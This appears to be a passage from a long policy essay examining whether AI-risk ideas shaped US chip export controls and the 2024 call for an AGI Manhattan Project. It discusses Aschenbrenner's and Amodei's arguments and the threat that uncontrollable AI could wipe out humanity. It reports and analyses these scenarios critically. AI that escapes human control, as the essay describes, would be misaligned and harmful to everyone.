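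Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched CSET, a Georgetown think tank, in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Its stated reasons suggest that it didn't want a race. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation complained that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which doesn't prevent accidents. It also worried about arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing the ability to. It thought the "single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse, and hoped that better-advised officials would be more careful.

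The foundation also listed reservations about the grant, including that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. It did not list the possibility that the same attention would feed the rivalry with China, a risk close to Bostrom's attention hazard.

CSET was only the first recipient. Open Philanthropy also paid for a technology policy fellowship, and it later gave money to RAND, the research institute that Matheny went on to lead. The largest of the gifts to RAND listed here, in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, went partly to a new centre for research on China. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation.)

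| Date | Recipient | Amount | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | CSET, to launch it | $55 million | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | $8 million | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | $38.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2022 | Technology policy fellowship, 2022 cohort | $2.9 million | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | Open Philanthropy |
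| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |
| After July 2024 | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $6 million | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Good Ventures |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total about $102 million, which is consistent with CSET's figure of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. All the listed gifts to RAND came after October 2022, so they can't have contributed to the original controls. Any financial link between Open Philanthropy and those controls must therefore have been through CSET.

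### From Georgetown to the White House

Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. While there he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's project on cybersecurity and AI, according to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

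Buchanan's first book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), applied to hacking between states the idea of the security dilemma, in which one country's precautions can alarm another. He also played a large part in the chip controls, and the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of them.

According to Transformer's summary, WIRED traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, who also became a White House technology adviser. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra later said that the United States and its allies had a significant advantage in chipmaking, and that the question was how long they could keep it. He favoured controlling the technology while China was still unable to make its own, reasoning that would also apply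 to other technologies, such as jet engines.

The Cairo Review goes further than WIRED, claiming that former CSET staff "heavily influenced" Sullivan's thinking about China and AI. That is plausible, but the essay gives little evidence for it. Transformer's account carries some weight because it includes CSET even though doing so is unflattering to Open Philanthropy, whose successor funds both Transformer and the centre where Liu is a resident journalist.

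Matheny, at least, therefore passes the contact test easily. What the others had absorbed is less clear. CSET's founding team included a former CIA specialist in Chinese technology and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control and strategic stability with China and Russia. Both would have had views on chips without reading Bostrom. CSET alumni also did not run the whole process. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is responsible for export controls, and its head was Alan Estevez. The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* introduces him as a long-serving defence official. Matheny left the White House about four months before the rule appeared, though much of the preparation was probably done by then.

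The Examiner, a conservative paper, focuses more on a possible conflict of interest. Moskovitz was a major investor in the first fundraising round of Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and later lobbied to keep chip controls. This is weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic was barely a company when Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and the Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

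RAND and the Horizon fellowships matter more for what came after the 2022 controls. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (cited in Lazzaro, 2023). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed the fellows, started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Fellows in Congress could have spread the idea of a race to AGI, but Congress did not write the October 2022 rule.

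RAND's influence on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is clearer. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* summarizes Politico's reporting and describes RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements. Politico also reported that Matheny and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott had worked together in the White House. In a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts. He also said the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

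Cruz wanted to discredit the order, so he had reason to exaggerate RAND's role. Still, drafts and matching recommendations are much better evidence of influence than shared employers. But they concern a section that required AI developers to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The network's best-documented success was therefore a safety regulation, which Cruz attacked for discouraging American innovation.

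### The reasons officials gave

Sullivan explained the new approach to export controls on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to continue the Commission's work. The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies. Sullivan said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced chips. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* connects this phrase with his description of AI and other technologies as "force multipliers".

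Someone who accepted the decisive-advantage claim might well talk like this, but so might someone who thought China was catching up and the old margin had become too thin. "Force multiplier" is a military term for anything that makes existing forces more effective, which is far less than a technology that makes everyone else's forces useless. Sullivan's slogan for the wider policy was "small yard, high fence". The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) explains that this meant protecting a small number of critical technologies very strongly. AI was one of several technologies the policy covered.

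Sullivan also said that export controls could hurt adversaries and, over time, "degrade their battlefield capabilities". He drew this lesson from the restrictions that the United States and its allies put on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Steinfeld (2025), who quotes the remark in a law journal, says the Biden administration saw restricting chips as a way to slow China's technical development and, by extension, its military.

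The official reasons for the October rule were similar. The Commerce Department said China used advanced chips and supercomputers to build military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. It also said China used them to commit human rights abuses, which would include surveillance. The rule's long title mentions supercomputers but not AI.

The Cairo Review's essay finds this justification unconvincing. It argues that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies working on civilian products, and that the most advanced Chinese AI work is not in modelling weapons on supercomputers. Officials sometimes believe weak reasons and act on them, so even if the essay is right, that does not show the military reasons were a cover for fear of Chinese AGI.

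The official text also can't settle the question alone. American export law lets the government restrict trade on national security and foreign policy grounds, so officials will justify a rule in those terms whatever their other motives. The timing of the controls is better evidence of those motives, and it suggests that AI was clearly a central target. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), former officials recall wanting to act before Chinese companies could get Nvidia's new H100, a chip designed largely for AI, and while China's own chipmaking was still constrained.

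A crisis over Taiwan also hastened the controls. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island in August 2022, China sent ships and almost two hundred aircraft towards it and fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that the reaction created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent. Later that month the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 and an older chip, the A100, in China. The former official denied that the controls were a direct response to Beijing's behaviour, but the crisis made them easier to impose, whatever officials believed about AGI.

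On the content test, the public case for the controls clearly reflects the idea that computing power drives AI. It shows only faint signs of the decisive-advantage claim, and most of those depend on how one reads a single phrase in a speech.

### What they said in private

The accusers may find more support in private discussions. In 2022 Sullivan ran an exercise out of the White House Situation Room on how an AI arms race with China might unfold and how the government would respond. The possibilities ranged from trade wars to real wars, and perhaps to the arrival of AGI, according to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, which summarises a report in The Verge. The details and results are classified, although Sullivan has admitted that the exercise didn't consider that a later government might roll back the controls.

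If Sullivan held the exercise before October, senior officials were thinking about AGI before they imposed the controls, and the timing objection is much weaker. That timing still wouldn't show that AGI was the reason for the controls. Planners are supposed to consider unlikely events, and an exercise that covers everything from tariffs to war gives officials several other reasons to restrict chips.

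The accusers' most quotable evidence is a column published two days before Biden left office. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every background conversation with his senior officials "came back to China". The officials also worried about misinformation and lost jobs, but in private, according to Axios, every move was meant to stop China from beating the United States in AI. They "basically said" that nothing else mattered. Transformer repeats the line without "basically", which makes a journalist's summary read more like the officials' own admission.

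Even taken literally, the remark shows that officials badly wanted to win, but it doesn't show what they thought the winner would get. The columnists wrote that the AI race wouldn't have one winner, because other countries would soon match any breakthrough or steal it. Sullivan, whom they interviewed on the record, said he was not "an AI doomer" and that Trump should try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. He could still have wanted to win, but he doesn't sound as if he thought the country that came second could never recover.

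The column appeared more than two years after the October controls. Transformer reports that senior officials became increasingly worried about AGI after ChatGPT. The administration expanded the controls in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which tried to limit China's access to American chips anywhere in the world. By then it had also adopted a national security memorandum on AI. The decisive-advantage claim is a more plausible explanation for these later measures than for the original rule, because officials who extend a policy may have reasons its designers lacked.

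Buchanan's own remarks also leave it unclear whether warnings of decisive advantage motivated the 2022 controls. In March 2025 he told New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that extraordinarily capable AI, roughly what people call AGI, would quite likely arrive during Trump's presidency. He expected it to bring great economic, military and intelligence benefits and thought the United States had to stay in the lead. This is close to the decisive-advantage claim, though a country can gain a great deal from coming first without gaining permanent dominance. He was also speaking after two years of very fast progress, so his remarks may not reflect what he believed in 2022. In his reply to the Examiner a year later, Buchanan said he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that America, "not China", led the world in AI and that the technology was safe. If he remembers correctly, he wanted American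 leadership before the excitement over ChatGPT, but that wish is common in Washington and doesn't require a belief in decisive advantage.

### Older rivalries and the hope of buying time

The defence can cite a long history of technology restrictions. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc through a body called COCOM, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares with the chip controls. The rivalry with China was also well advanced before Biden took office. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) cites Trump's 2017 National Security Strategy, the first to treat China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress then stopped federal agencies from buying equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

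Shortages during the pandemic made officials worry about supply chains as well as individual Chinese companies. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support chipmaking at home, and the export controls followed two months later. According to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, China had set out to replace foreign chips with Chinese ones two years before Trump's inauguration, with more than $100 billion in subsidies. The two governments were already competing over semiconductors when AGI was still a fringe subject in Washington.

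Given this history, Biden would probably have imposed some kind of chip control whatever CSET's former staff believed, but the history doesn't fully explain the one he chose. Trump had mostly targeted particular companies, whereas the October rule restricted a whole country's access to the hardware for advanced AI. People who had spent years thinking about computing power would have been useful in designing such a rule. The AI risk community's main contribution may have been technical knowledge that made US policy in an existing rivalry more effective, even if nobody involved expected AI to give the winner a decisive advantage.

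Some supporters of the controls were also motivated by safety, which the accusation leaves out. A cautious developer with a two-year lead can spend a year on safety and still be first. Control over chips could also help enforce safety rules, and The Cairo Review's essay says Anthropic came to see it partly in that way. These supporters hoped that slowing China down would make the race less reckless. They found allies among national security hawks, who wanted the same policy to keep China's military behind.

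A lead over China improves safety only if someone uses it for that purpose. The Biden administration didn't offer China a mutual slowdown when it imposed the controls, and American companies were competing with one another, so none of them had much room to slow down even with a lead over China. Supporters could reply that the controls at least preserved a later government's option to negotiate a mutual slowdown. But such a deal requires trust as well as leverage, and cutting off a rival's chips tends to reduce trust.

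If the model by Stafford and colleagues is right, export controls that left China only slightly behind could make it more likely to take risks with safety. In 2022, nobody could be sure how far behind the controls would leave China.

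## The 2024 essays and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In 2022, the decisive-advantage claim was hard to find in officials' statements about chips. By 2024, prominent people from AI companies were publicly arguing at length for it, or for something close to it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently lost his job at OpenAI, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October. In November, a commission that advises Congress called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. Some members of the AI risk community concluded almost immediately that their own ideas were to blame.

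### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner was closely connected to that community. Before joining OpenAI, he worked for the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation with close ties to effective altruism. At OpenAI, he worked on a team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) thanks several people for "formative discussions", including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, who helped build the 2013 model of teams that trade safety for speed.

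He began with two trends: the computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain. Together, these would increase effective computing power 10,000-fold over four years, but he expected closer to 100,000-fold. He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools and work alone. He compared OpenAI's models from four years earlier to a preschooler and its latest to a smart high-school student. Another jump of that size, he argued, made it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in algorithms in a single year, and superintelligence would follow.

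The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* bases its military argument on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military invention into less than ten years. A lead of one to three years might then give as great a military advantage as the coalition had over Iraq, and in a very fast takeoff a few months might be enough.

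Aschenbrenner knew that nuclear weapons were the obvious objection, since Iraq had none. He answered that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, huge swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Fearon's case against a disarming strike applies to all of this, and Aschenbrenner didn't estimate how likely the whole operation was to work. One reader who accepted much of his forecast still couldn't see how a drone that small would carry a useful battery. Also, one side in the Gulf War already had a generation of better weapons in the field, while a government with a year's lead in AI would still have to build them.

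Aschenbrenner treated a Chinese race to AGI as a future possibility, writing about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He thought China could make good enough chips, though at greater cost, and could steal the algorithms because security at American laboratories was so poor. China had also added about as much electricity capacity in the previous decade as the United States had in total. He expected the same advances that alarmed Washington to alarm Beijing. Although he admitted that he didn't know what China's leaders intended, he recommended assuming a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort".

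In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would be running some kind of AGI programme by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers at a secure site. He didn't think this required nationalisation, since the laboratories might merge more or less voluntarily and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He argued that private companies couldn't keep out Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should have sole command of a weapon more powerful than the nuclear arsenal.

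The last step of Aschenbrenner's argument concerned safety. He took loss of control seriously and expected that a six-month pause might be needed in the middle of the most dangerous period, which would be possible for a country with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. He therefore wanted the United States to build a "healthy lead" and, if necessary, "cash in" part of it. He dismissed a treaty agreed beforehand as fanciful, because a state that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. He thought the United States should seek a deal once it was clearly going to win. It would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for China giving up its own programme.

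Some supporters of the chip controls had the same hope, but for a much smaller prize. The deal's weak point is its timing, which invites the attack that Katzke and Futerman warn of in *The Manhattan Trap*. Aschenbrenner saw the danger and wrote that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous". He hoped the offer would prevent an attack, but to accept it, China's leaders would have to trust a country that would soon be able to break its word without consequences.

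Aschenbrenner's essay makes the whole decisive-advantage claim explicitly. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis, so he stood to gain if people believed him, though he may also have believed it himself.

### Amodei's coalition and Tegmark's reply

"Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the good that AI might do. Amodei later described it, in "The Adolescence of Technology", as a picture of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks. But in a part about how democracies could come out ahead, he proposed an "entente strategy".

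Under the plan, a coalition of democracies tries to get a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chains, building fast, and denying or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. The coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It also shares the benefits of AI, in a passage that *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes, with "a wider and wider group of countries" that agree to support its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries join, the holdouts become isolated, until they too are better off giving up the competition and taking the benefits than facing a stronger opponent.

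Amodei's version is less stark than Aschenbrenner's. He wrote about a group of countries that might have to use diplomacy to turn their superiority into something more durable. A reader could accept his plan without believing that the first superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. The plan still requires the coalition to get ahead and stay ahead while its rivals can see what it is doing. In both essays, the rival gets a serious offer only after it has lost, and neither essay says much about what the rival would do before then.

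The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks, replied within days. He wrote in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy was gaining support among national security, technology and AI safety people in America and allied countries. Amodei and RAND called it the entente, he said, while others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". The post's full title began with "The Hopium Wars". Hopium is slang for hope that works like a drug, and Tegmark meant the hope that somebody would learn to control superintelligence before somebody built it.

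Tegmark's main argument is that the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, whereas everyone loses as soon as anyone builds AI that nobody can control. He called the race to build such AI a suicide race. By this argument, it is in the United States' own interest to stop its companies from building AI they can't control, whatever China does, and China has the same reason to stop its companies. Both could still develop AI tools that people can control and compete over those.

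This argument works very well if failure is nearly certain. If failure is only fairly likely, fear of the rival can still outweigh the danger, as in the trust dilemma, and Amodei could reply that a lead gives developers time to work on control. He and Tegmark disagree about how hard the control problem is, but they largely agree about how valuable winning would be if it were solved.

Tegmark's reply also makes it hard to say that the AI risk community as a whole recommended racing. He has since said that people who identify with AI safety have increasingly split into two camps, one of which wants to "race to superintelligence safely". People in that camp usually argue that superintelligence is coming anyway, so their own group should build it. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both fit that description fairly well, but Tegmark clearly doesn't.

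### Who read them

Many people in Washington reportedly read *Situational Awareness*, but the evidence that specific people read it is thinner and varies widely in quality.

Ivanka Trump, the essay's best-known public admirer, recommended it in a post on X in September 2024, about six weeks before her father won the presidential election. But she had no government job, and her post doesn't show that she pressed the essay's conclusions on her father. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later speculated, plausibly, that her post might have mattered more than the commission's report, given how much weight Donald Trump puts on personal loyalty.

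Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read anything similar to the 2024 essays. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario that a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had published the month before. It imagines an American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival follows close behind. In one of its two endings, the Americans keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. Vance said that he worried about this sort of thing. When Douthat asked whether the government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans could then be enslaved by Chinese AI.

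Vance's answer is first-hand evidence, and it passes the contact test more clearly than anything about the 2024 essays does. It is also the kind of response the accusers fear. He had read a story in which racing kills everyone, and when asked about stopping, he gave a reason to keep going. But the scenario hardly encourages racing, and Vance didn't need it to distrust China. His answer shows that he still saw China as a rival after reading the warning, not that the warning made him see it that way.

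The remaining evidence is weaker than these two and comes from documents. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how spies and saboteurs might threaten a national programme, links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and Aschenbrenner's essay one after another. Its readers would have met all three together, but this is better evidence about its writers than about anyone in office. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, argues that the "Free World" should win the AGI race and that the military profession should advise policymakers accordingly. Its language closely resembles Aschenbrenner's, but also that of the Cold War, which both writers could have learned from many places.

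The weakest evidence is a remark on the Effective Altruism Forum that "many important people", none of them named, had read the essay and that Aschenbrenner had promoted it hard. This is hearsay, though it may well be true, since the essay was a sensation in San Francisco and easy to share. A private briefing for a cabinet secretary would be far more important than any of this public evidence, but much less likely to leave a public record.

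### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The twelve-member commission cannot make policy. Its *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations, including an end to the duty-free exemption for imported parcels worth less than $800. The first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

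The AGI recommendation asked Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund them. It also asked Congress to have the defence secretary give parts of the AI industry a "DX rating", which moves a project's orders to the front of the queue at its suppliers. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in Reuters that the commission gave no specific investment strategy. All twelve members voted for the report.

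The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched people would meet the first half of this definition but not the second, so the commission was asking Congress to fund a crash programme without making clear what would count as finishing it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely, who was writing a book on the race to build superintelligence, looked for evidence behind the proposal. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the parts that recommended racing to it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found nothing in the report to support this. He also found basic mistakes, including a reference to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description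 of OpenAI as a model. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded a build-up to match a Soviet missile force that turned out to consist of four intercontinental missiles.

One commenter reasonably pointed out that Lovely's own evidence about China relied on an official plan from 2017, that nearly everyone had changed their minds about AI since then, and that public statements reveal little about private intentions. The commenter also thought the technical slips were irrelevant, since someone who is vague about ChatGPT can still be right about AGI. Lovely replied that a commission with this brief had failed to find any sign of a Chinese race, and that this failure was itself fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one.

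The commission received classified briefings in addition to using public sources, and it puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so the missing evidence could be classified. But one commissioner has described how the Manhattan Project idea came up, and his account makes that less likely.

Michael Kuiken told Axios, in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), that he had put the idea "on the table". He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This is an argument for acting without evidence, which isn't irrational if the prize is big enough. So the proposal didn't rest on a finding about China, and Helberg's flat statement that China was racing went further than was necessary for Kuiken's argument.

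Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the United States government had it, and that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", but most of his answer was about who should own AGI rather than whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver, by then the commission's vice-chair, said he would be more worried if America were complacent while China surged ahead.

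### How far the trail leads back to the essays

*Situational Awareness* could have influenced the recommendation, which appeared five months later. The commission says its report was current as of 11 October 2024, the day Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", so his essay came too late unless a commissioner saw a draft.

The commission's hearings don't show a link either. It held six that year, with 59 witnesses, on subjects that included unsafe consumer goods, China's role in the Middle East and China's stockpiling for a conflict. The hearing on emerging technologies took place in February, four months before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. If the commissioners knew of the essay, they learned of it privately, through their own reading or conversations. Kuiken didn't mention it when he explained his reasons to Axios.

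The content is more suggestive. In Aschenbrenner's account, officials ask whether they need "an AGI Manhattan Project", and the government then works through contracts with private companies. The commission wanted its Manhattan Project to work the same way. Kuiken told Axios that his own reason for this approach was that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on industry. Altman had already used the phrase "AGI Manhattan Project" with intelligence officials in 2017. Anyone describing a large, urgent programme could have made the comparison with the bomb.

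The recommendation also differs from Aschenbrenner's argument. He wanted a lead partly to allow time for work on safety, which the recommendation doesn't mention. It also omits his most urgent demand, to lock down the laboratories before China could steal their work. A commissioner who had read him closely and agreed with him would surely have put security first, because Aschenbrenner thought a project without it would amount to building superintelligence for Beijing. Helberg contradicted him on China's intentions. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, so at least one commissioner had connections to an industry that might expect some of the contracts.

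Helberg argued for urgency on the grounds that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". Historians commonly make this point, and it is much weaker than the claim that AI would give a decisive advantage. Kuiken came closer to that claim when he said it was critical for America to be the "first mover". So the commission probably took the idea of AGI as a prize from a discussion that the AI risk community did much to start. By Aschenbrenner's own account, AGI had become a subject for major Senate hearings and international summits in 2023, so commissioners had many chances to hear about it before he wrote his essay. The claim that they got the idea from his essay in particular is an inference from dates and a shared metaphor.

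The recommendation's effects were also modest. In February 2025 the commissioners were still promoting it to legislators, who were mostly focused on the budget. The Trump administration later compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, to the Manhattan Project. Some people whom critics of the warnings might expect to support a Manhattan Project for AGI opposed it. *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, had joined Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in opposing a government-backed push for AGI. Hendrycks's centre had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

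### "We contributed to this"

News of the recommendation started an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum about who was to blame. One member, who had spent all day crying about it, wrote that an arms race was about the least safe way to build AGI, "and we contributed to this". The member said the community had been "totally careless and self aggrandizing" and that its background work predated Aschenbrenner's involvement.

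Another member of the effective altruism community thought the recommendations were very bad but did not feel responsible for them. The member questioned whether the community had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on beating China, since most effective altruists seemed to oppose starting a great-power conflict. Someone replied that Aschenbrenner probably wouldn't have written the essay if the community hadn't existed and people such as Karnofsky hadn't mentored him. The member accepted this but still denied that the whole community was to blame, arguing that nuclear weapons would not have existed without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that it wasn't obvious that better ethics among physicists would have prevented them.

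A harsher commenter said the movement had always told people that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful, so it should not be surprised that some of them ignored the warnings about danger and took the rest as a reason to build it first. Another member replied, "Should I lie to people?" This member argued that AI probably was going to be powerful and that people would notice as it happened. A good part of the movement had also argued for keeping quiet about it, the member said, so not everyone in it would deserve equal blame.

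The discussion then turned to the chip controls. One member called them a declaration of hostility and said that somebody who wanted to prevent an arms race couldn't have picked a worse policy. Another said they had thought the same at the time, and that seeing effective altruists celebrate the controls as a success had made them doubt the movement's future work on AI policy. By contrast, a commenter on a second thread, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, thought that, setting aside the risks of AI, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible.

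None of these people had inside knowledge of the commission, and people often exaggerate their own part in a disaster, so their guilt is poor evidence of influence. Their admissions are better evidence about their own community, which they did know. Nobody in the exchange disputed that Aschenbrenner's ideas had grown out of it. The two sides disagreed about whether a community is responsible for what one member does with its ideas, a moral question that better evidence about Washington wouldn't settle. The comment about "setting aside" the risks separated the prize from the danger in half a sentence, even on a forum where people discuss the danger constantly.

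### Would the state have woken anyway?

Aschenbrenner anticipated the charge of advocacy by writing that his main claim was "not normative, but descriptive". He predicted that a government AGI project would come whether or not people liked the idea. He compared this to the start of the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. That response came because everyone could see the threat, not because of an essay. He expected a frightening demonstration of AI, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons, to have the same effect.

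Gideon Futerman, who later wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Katzke, rejected this defence in the summer of 2024. He argued that the essay was performative, meaning that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps make governments treat it as one. He drew on securitisation theory and on Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis on how great powers responded to threats to all of humanity, from atomic weapons to climate change. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when a narrative about protecting the nation took precedence over one about protecting everyone. They did better on the ozone layer and biological weapons, where the broader narrative had more success.

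Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's essay and six of "humanity". Of its seven uses of "existential", three are about a race with China and only one is clearly about AI's threat to the species. Word counts are a crude measure, and a little unfair to an essay with a whole chapter on the difficulty of controlling superhuman AI. But the essay's remedy is national throughout, and Aschenbrenner gave the alternatives very little room, dismissing a pause as clearly "not the way".

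Sears's cases may not show that the national story caused the failure, because governments may have chosen that story when their rivalry was already severe, in which case the rivalry caused both. Futerman is more persuasive about the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety. To get the lead, officials have to be convinced that the nation's survival depends on being first, but they then have to relax and use it while a rival is still trying to catch up. Futerman pointed out that the original Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb effort had failed.

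He also pointed out that if AGI will cost so much that only a mobilised state can pay for it, then a state that isn't mobilised won't get it soon. Anyone who persuades the government to mobilise is therefore bringing the danger nearer, not just predicting it. This argument holds only if private companies can't raise the money themselves.

Even a reader who agreed with many of the essay's forecasts complained that it seemed designed to make its story come true. It told people that a tiny elite had seen the future, that the outcome was inevitable, and that the best of them would soon be working on The Project. The chapter on The Project ends with "See you in the desert, friends", a reference to the laboratory at Los Alamos.

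Aschenbrenner's own history of the bomb weakens his defence somewhat. Leo Szilard saw early that a bomb was possible, and he drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Officials then wasted about two years. A British report of March 1941 concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but it sat unread for months before the full programme began in December. Aschenbrenner told this as a story about governments that are slow to act but eventually do. It equally shows experts pressing officials until they acted, and many historians would say that without those experts the bomb would have come later, perhaps after the war.

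He came close to conceding this. The open question, he wrote, was "not if but when", and if a project was inevitable, then "earlier seems better". An essay that brought a government project forward by two years would matter a great deal, especially in a contest that he thought a lead of a few months could decide. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that the "if" is also open. It describes the bomb as an unusual case whose pattern most military technologies don't follow, so the main issue is which hard step America could stop China from reproducing. If that step is making chips, a government could restrict chips and leave the laboratories alone.

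So far Washington has behaved more like that than like Aschenbrenner's forecast. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviews the predictions and finds those about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls were not the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. The money for computing arrived without a state takeover, which also weakens Futerman's point about cost. Aschenbrenner expected the government project between late 2026 and 2028, so he may yet be right. But the government has had his essay for more than two years, and a commission's advice to act on the same idea for nearly two, and it has been slow to act on either.

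## What governments adopted and what they left out

Critics say officials adopted the warning's claim that AI could bring a decisive advantage but left out the danger. Five US documents, two from the Biden administration and three from the Trump administration, show how far this is true.

### Five documents in date order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, for which RAND supplied drafts, in October 2023. The order is mainly about safety and doesn't describe a race. Biden wanted the United States to lead in AI, but he also told officials to promote safety principles in other countries, "including our competitors".

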